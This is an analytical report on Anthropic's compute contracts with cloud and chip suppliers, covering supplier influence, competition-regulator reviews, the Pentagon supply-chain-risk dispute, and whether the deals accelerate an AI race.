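The "circular financing" criticism is that a supplier's investment in Anthropic can return to the supplier as revenue. Suppose Amazon pays a dollar for new Anthropic shares, and Anthropic later uses it to pay an AWS bill. Amazon records the dollar as cloud revenue and still owns the shares. If investors take the AWS sale as evidence of demand for AI, both companies may become more valuable, and Amazon can then report a gain on its stake. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic, according to Nolan.

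Critics of such arrangements argue that the supplier is partly paying for its own sales, so its revenue overstates demand from outside customers. The arrangement also concentrates risk, because if demand for Claude collapsed, Amazon could lose cloud revenue and much of the value of its stake at the same time.

The main argument against supplier control is that most of Anthropic's money comes from elsewhere. Its spending on compute and infrastructure fell from about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 percent in the first half of 2026, when revenue reached $16.3 billion. Anthropic (2026) said in April that more than 1,000 business customers were each spending over $1 million a year. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

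Some of that money came from suppliers. Amazon had invested about $13 billion and Google at least $13.75 billion. Including the full amounts that Microsoft and Nvidia promised, the total is about $42 billion, or 30 percent of what Anthropic had raised. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also provide part of Anthropic's revenue, because they buy Claude for their own use or products.

Still, Anthropic has committed to pay Google and Amazon much more than it would receive from them. Google's $10 billion investment and the further $20 billion would cover about a quarter of Anthropic's minimum payments to Google. The money from Amazon's 2026 agreement would cover less than a fifth of the minimum for AWS. Supplier money therefore can't fund most of Anthropic's spending on these contracts. The criticism applies much better to Broadcom's notes, which Anthropic can use only to pay Broadcom.

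### What competition regulators found

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a partnership as a merger if one company gains "material influence" over the other. Such influence can come from supply contracts or loans as well as votes. In 2024, the target company also had to have UK revenue above £70 million, or the two companies together had to supply at least 25 percent of some product or service in the UK.

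The CMA closed its Amazon review in September 2024 because the partnership met neither size test. It therefore did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic (*Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, 2024), but it said that a compute contract could create such influence by making an AI developer dependent on its supplier. Amazon had the right to advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. According to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*, Amazon was also entitled to hear first about any possible change of control, so that it could make a counteroffer.

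Two months later the CMA concluded that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic, for reasons set out in *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). Google had no votes or board seat, and other investors had the same or similar rights to advise managers. The CMA also read many internal documents, which showed a lot of contact between the companies, mostly about technical matters, but no evidence that Anthropic was deferring to Google's interests. Anthropic responded that it was "an independent company", the East Anglian Daily Times reported.

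The CMA's decision is good evidence about 2024, but Google's relationship with Anthropic has changed a lot since then. The CMA's guidance gives the example of a lender that could threaten to withdraw a loan facility unless a company adopted a particular policy. Google's right to defer funding is weaker than that, because it depends on revenue targets, not on Anthropic's policies. But Google had no financing agreement on this scale in 2024. The revenue test would probably no longer prevent a review. If British customers provided just 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, they spent more than £100 million in six months.

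In the United States, the FTC's January 2025 staff report covered Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google, but it was a market study and did not decide whether anyone had broken the law. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said the report showed how these partnerships could lock AI developers in and deprive start-ups of important inputs. FTC staff also found that cloud partners could see sensitive technical and business information that others might not have.

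Ferguson disagreed with part of the report in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which a second commissioner joined. He became the FTC's chairman three days later. In August 2025, the law firm Troutman still considered the report's significance uncertain (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025).

The most direct threat to Google's stake came from a separate US antitrust case over online search. After a court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally monopolized that market, the Justice Department proposed that Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. It dropped that demand in March 2025 and asked instead for advance notice of future AI investments. The court's decision on remedies that September let Google keep the stake.

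### Google as shareholder, supplier and rival

Google's Gemini models compete directly with Claude, and Google could use every TPU it rents to Anthropic for Gemini instead. Google owns 14 percent of Anthropic, so it gains 14 cents from each dollar of value Anthropic adds, but it keeps all the profit from Gemini. When a customer switches from Gemini to Claude, Google probably loses overall unless its income from renting chips to Anthropic makes up the difference.

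Google's leverage is mostly over future purchases. If it refused to deliver capacity that Anthropic had already bought, it would risk a serious breach of contract that could release Anthropic from its minimum payments. But Google could charge more for the next order, or give Gemini priority when a new chip was scarce. There is no public evidence that Google has done either to hurt Anthropic. It has sold Anthropic more capacity each year and has guaranteed rent at Anthropic's data centers with Fluidstack.

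Anthropic would suffer much more than Google if they fell out. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that the yearly value of Anthropic's supply commitment equals 4.1 percent of total revenue at Google's parent, Alphabet, 2.1 percent at Microsoft and 1.5 percent at Amazon. The minimum commitment with Google alone averages about 40 percent of what Anthropic was spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Some other suppliers depend heavily on Anthropic. Its commitments equal 39 percent of revenue at Broadcom and 63 percent at SpaceX, and about 23 times revenue at Nscale.

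Suppliers can also affect Anthropic without votes or contracts. In June 2026 Amazon's cybersecurity researchers found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, and their report alarmed the US government. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a more powerful model, Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users (Associated Press, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026). The restrictions lasted until the end of the month. Amazon sells Claude too, so it had little to gain from the withdrawal, but a supplier's technical findings can disrupt Anthropic's business more than most shareholders' votes could.

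### The Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense put the cloud partners under outside pressure. Anthropic barred customers from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses", and it refused two days later. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion, Hegseth formally designated Claude a supply-chain risk on March 3. The department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

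Hegseth also ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are military contractors, so if they had obeyed it in full, Anthropic would have lost most of its compute. But the formal notice was narrower. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts.

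All three cloud companies kept selling Claude for nondefense work. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could continue, and Google and Amazon made similar statements on March 6, according to *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026). The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* lists the products, including Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock. But the defense contractor Lockheed Martin said it would look to other AI providers. The cloud companies also kept supplying compute, and in April Google and Amazon announced much larger contracts with Anthropic.

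Anthropic refused the government's demand even though refusing created a problem for its suppliers, which is fairly good evidence that they did not control its policies. But it was a limited test of the suppliers' loyalty, because the narrow notice let them keep both their military contracts and their income from Anthropic. Nobody knows what they would have done if they had had to choose between the two.

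The courts have so far reached different results. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Lin also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order to contractors. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation under a 2018 procurement law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority found it reasonable for Hegseth to worry that a heavily restricted model might stop working during a military operation.

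Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was apparently still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse's main evidence is that the full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

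### Whether several suppliers make Anthropic independent

Anthropic's best argument for its independence is that no single supplier can shut it down. The CMA gave weight to this in 2024, noting that Anthropic had arranged its supply so as not to depend on one company. If Google delayed a shipment of TPUs, Anthropic would lose capacity, perhaps a great deal, but it could still train and run Claude on chips from Amazon and Nvidia. Google therefore could not use the delay to dictate how Anthropic ran its business.

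The objection is that the minimum payments commit Anthropic to Google, Amazon and Microsoft at the same time. Having several suppliers helps Anthropic bargain over new purchases, but helps much less with spending it has already promised.

How much this matters depends on Anthropic's growth. The three minimums are mostly fixed, so if Anthropic's revenue keeps rising, they will take up a smaller share of its budget, and it will have more new business to give whichever supplier offers the best terms. If revenue falls, Anthropic will owe all three at once, and Google may be able to defer its financing. Having several suppliers protects Anthropic fairly well if one of them fails or turns hostile, but not if demand for Claude falls.

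## Whether the deals speed up an AI race

Anthropic's contracts would leave it short of money if demand for Claude fell. Critics also worry that the same contracts push it to develop AI faster than is safe. Racing here means that AI companies move faster, or take less care, than they would if their rivals were not doing the same. The argument that Anthropic's compute deals encourage racing has four premises:

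- More compute brings more capable models sooner.
- The deals add to the world's supply of AI chips, and do not merely decide who gets them.
- Rivals answer with deals of their own.
- Fixed payments make it costly for Anthropic to slow down.

### How much compute goes into new models

Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by Forlini, says its most advanced models depend on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". Press accounts disagree about how much of that compute goes to research. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Kahn reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion, which is about 27 percent of the total if all $2.4 billion went to compute. That leaves about $6.5 billion, most of it for research and training.

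Kahn also reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute for research alone, and Garfinkle (2026) gives the same figure in *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*. That figure cannot be right, because it is more than Anthropic's total spending on compute. R&D World gives $9.74 billion as Anthropic's whole research and development budget, which would include salaries.

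Research's share of Anthropic's compute spending has grown. Kahn's figures imply that serving customers accounted for about $1.0 billion of the $2.3 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2025. Spending on compute for everything else therefore rose about fivefold in a year, from $1.3 billion to $6.5 billion.

Anthropic estimated that safety work took only about 6 percent of its AI research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI models took about 12 percent. Anthropic can therefore use compute to speed up progress in two ways, by training larger models or by running more copies of Claude as researchers.

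AP (2026), citing METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in late 2026 as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the speedup came from extra compute and how much from better methods.

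An AI developer can compete with a rival that has more compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and spending, judged that Anthropic was "almost certainly well behind" OpenAI in compute in 2025. Anthropic still overtook OpenAI in revenue, as Josh You and Lynette Bye note in *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Revenue is an imperfect measure of capability, but Anthropic could hardly have done this with much weaker models. Good research can evidently make up for some missing compute, though the same researchers would probably have made faster progress with more chips.

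### New chips or a larger share of existing ones

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026). Anthropic's spending on compute has grown faster, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. Because the price of compute has been falling, Anthropic's computing power has probably grown even faster than its spending, so it must be taking a larger share of the world's chips.

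The SpaceXAI contracts are the clearest example of a deal that shifts computing power from one AI developer to another, because Anthropic is renting GPUs that SpaceX owns and could have used for its own models. Such a deal may help Anthropic and slow SpaceXAI, with little effect on the industry as a whole.

The deals could speed up an AI race even without increasing chip production, by moving chips to frontier developers, the few companies building the most capable models. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute does not go to these companies. If Anthropic outbids a company that would have used the chips to recommend videos, frontier developers as a group have more compute.

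The deals probably increase the total supply of compute in the long run. Suppliers are more willing to build when a customer has promised to pay, and Sean calculates that the $110 billion minimum in the Amazon deal equals about 19 percent of the AWS order backlog. In the short run, other customers might have bought the same capacity if Anthropic had not. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on capital projects that year and still fall short of demand. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) argues from Anthropic's own expansion that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. If so, the limit is more likely to be the speed at which suppliers can make chips and connect them to power, which another large order cannot immediately increase.

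The sales data do not show that the deals have sped up production. Quarterly chip sales grew faster in 2023 than they have since. However, most of the capacity Anthropic ordered in 2026 will arrive in 2027 or later, so its effect would not yet be visible. Growth might also have slowed further without such orders.

### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic react to each other

OpenAI signed most of its best-known compute deals within two months in the autumn of 2025, while Anthropic was announcing its own.

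| Date | Buyer | Supplier | Announced or reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Oracle | About $300 billion over about five years |
| October 6, 2025 | OpenAI | AMD | 6 gigawatts |
| October 13, 2025 | OpenAI | Broadcom | 10 gigawatts |
| October 23, 2025 | Anthropic | Google | Up to one million TPUs, "tens of billions of dollars" |
| October 28, 2025 | OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion |
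| November 3, 2025 | OpenAI | Amazon | $38 billion over seven years |
| November 12, 2025 | Anthropic | Fluidstack | $50 billion |
| November 18, 2025 | Anthropic | Microsoft | $30 billion |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Google and Broadcom | Five gigawatts |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Amazon | More than $100 billion over ten years |

OpenAI's deals were mostly larger and earlier, so they were not a response to the very large commitments Anthropic made in 2026. Anthropic was probably the one following, if either company was following the other. Anthropic had narrowed the gap by September 2026, when Parekh compared its $517 billion in commitments with OpenAI's $750 billion.

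In April 2026, OpenAI wrote to investors that its computing capacity gave it an advantage over Anthropic, and a week later Anthropic announced its Amazon deal. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* interprets the deal as a signal that Anthropic would spend heavily to compete on infrastructure. OpenAI's letter may have affected how Anthropic presented the deal, but it is very unlikely to have caused it, because companies rarely negotiate a ten-year, $100 billion contract in a week.

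Growing demand better explains the timing of the deals. You and Bye estimate that the two companies' combined annual revenue rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic's share of that growth strained its capacity. It began charging its heaviest business users more, and some consumers complained that Claude had got worse. In May, Parekh reported Amodei as saying that rapid growth had greatly increased the company's need for compute.

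Companies responding to the same demand may still be racing, however. A company that cannot serve its customers may lose them to a rival, so each has a reason to buy more compute than it would without competitors. Investors and commentators also give companies less reason for restraint when they treat it as a mistake, even if nobody is copying a particular deal. Kim, for example, concluded in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic would probably be hurt by having underestimated demand.

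### Amodei on buying too much compute

AI companies have to order compute years before they know how much revenue it will bring in. At a New York Times conference in December 2025, Amodei said Anthropic could lose customers to competitors if it bought too little compute, and might not earn enough to pay its suppliers if it bought too much. According to EconoTimes, he said Anthropic planned around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expected to beat about nine times in ten.

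Amodei also complained that some companies were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks. Kim understood this as a reference to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In February 2026 Amodei said Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some competitors.

Anthropic's purchase commitments and future leases have grown from about $105 billion at the end of 2025 to $895.4 billion. Its revenue grew almost as quickly, from an annual rate of $9 billion to about $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the commitments rose from roughly 12 times annual revenue to 13 times. By this rough measure, Anthropic is only slightly less cautious than it was, but it would lose far more money if its forecasts were wrong.

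### How long Anthropic could afford to pause

Anthropic's costs are much more certain than its income. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services. As of October, about 70 percent of Anthropic's infrastructure contracts, by value, could not be cancelled (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026). Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

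A simple example shows how much room it has. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, and $69.8 billion of its commitments fell due in the following 12 months. With no revenue and no other costs, the money would last

$131.9 billion ÷ $69.8 billion per year ≈ 1.9 years.

The November 10 amendment raised the amount due to $70.7 billion, which barely changes the answer.

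Later payments are larger, however. Anthropic expected $447.5 billion of its commitments to fall due by the end of 2030. The part due after the first 12 months averages about $116 billion a year. If payments rose to that level right after the first 12 months, the money would last about a year and a half in total.

Other omissions make the example too pessimistic. Anthropic could borrow another $14.8 billion under existing credit agreements. It could also leave the SpaceXAI contracts in the spring of 2027, which would save at least $12 billion by September if the $69.8 billion includes those payments. The Associated Press reported that the November 2026 share sale was worth about $81 billion. If Anthropic received all of it, the money would last about three years at the first year's rate, or a little over two if payments rose to $116 billion after 12 months. But Anthropic may have received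 less, because existing shareholders keep the proceeds of any shares they sold.

The least realistic assumption is that Anthropic would have no revenue, because it could stop training more capable models and keep selling the ones it has. If sales stayed at their third-quarter level, they would cover nearly all of the first year's compute payments, leaving the reserves for salaries and other costs. If payments were $116 billion a year, the same sales would cover less than 60 percent of them. Anthropic could probably afford a one-year pause, but a pause of several years would require higher sales, new funding or easier contract terms.

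The contracts also do not require Anthropic to use its chips for training, since it owes the same minimum payments whether it trains a new model, serves customers or does safety research. A pause in training could reduce its revenue, because customers might switch to a rival that kept improving its models. That risk would be much smaller if every company paused together, so the contracts discourage Anthropic from pausing alone much more than from joining an industry-wide slowdown.

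### Anthropic's case for building at the frontier

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, so it generally did not publish research on them. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research before offering it to the public. It also argued that some safety problems appear only in large, capable models, so researchers need access to such models to study those problems.

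Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's "middle way" is to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that others compete with it on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". On this view, the compute deals help safety because a company with weak models and few customers would have little influence over its rivals.

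The argument depends on Anthropic being more careful than its competitors and on their following its example. If they copy its spending but not its precautions, its place at the frontier helps speed up the race.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed it to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with a model's dangers. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026, reasoning that stopping alone would do little good if less careful competitors carried on. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would now delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

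In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to improve AI more slowly, so that work on the risks could keep up. He said progress had been drastically fast since roughly that summer. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of frontier development. Anthropic has said it will admit outside evaluators voluntarily. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus makes clear that Anthropic will not slow down on its own.

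### Critics of the deals and the public listing

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) doubts that AI companies should set their own pace. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race, preparing to sell shares, and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but argues that one executive's good intentions cannot change the fact that a few lightly regulated companies are competing for customers and investors.

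Mowshowitz criticizes Anthropic's business plan. He reads the prospectus to mean that the plan depends on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Yet Amodei wants the law to limit the same process. The two positions are consistent only if the limit applies to every company, and until it does, Anthropic plans to go faster.

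The public listing could strengthen that incentive, because new shareholders will expect the growth that justified the price they paid. Anthropic has some legal protection against this pressure. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly and the interests of people its conduct affects. The trust and the founders can also outvote public shareholders. These arrangements let Anthropic accept lower profits, but they do not reduce what it owes its suppliers.

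Anthropic was still signing compute contracts in October 2026, a month after Amodei called for a slowdown. This is consistent with his position, since he had not proposed that Anthropic slow down alone, and the company could use the chips for safety research or existing customers. But every new contract raises the revenue Anthropic needs, which makes pausing more expensive if its rivals refuse to join.

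Compute records could show whether an AI company had really slowed down. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that AI companies report how they divide their compute, and said it would expect its own figures to change if companies coordinated their pace of development. If Anthropic slowed its work on more capable models but kept all its chips, the share of compute going to safety research or customers should rise.
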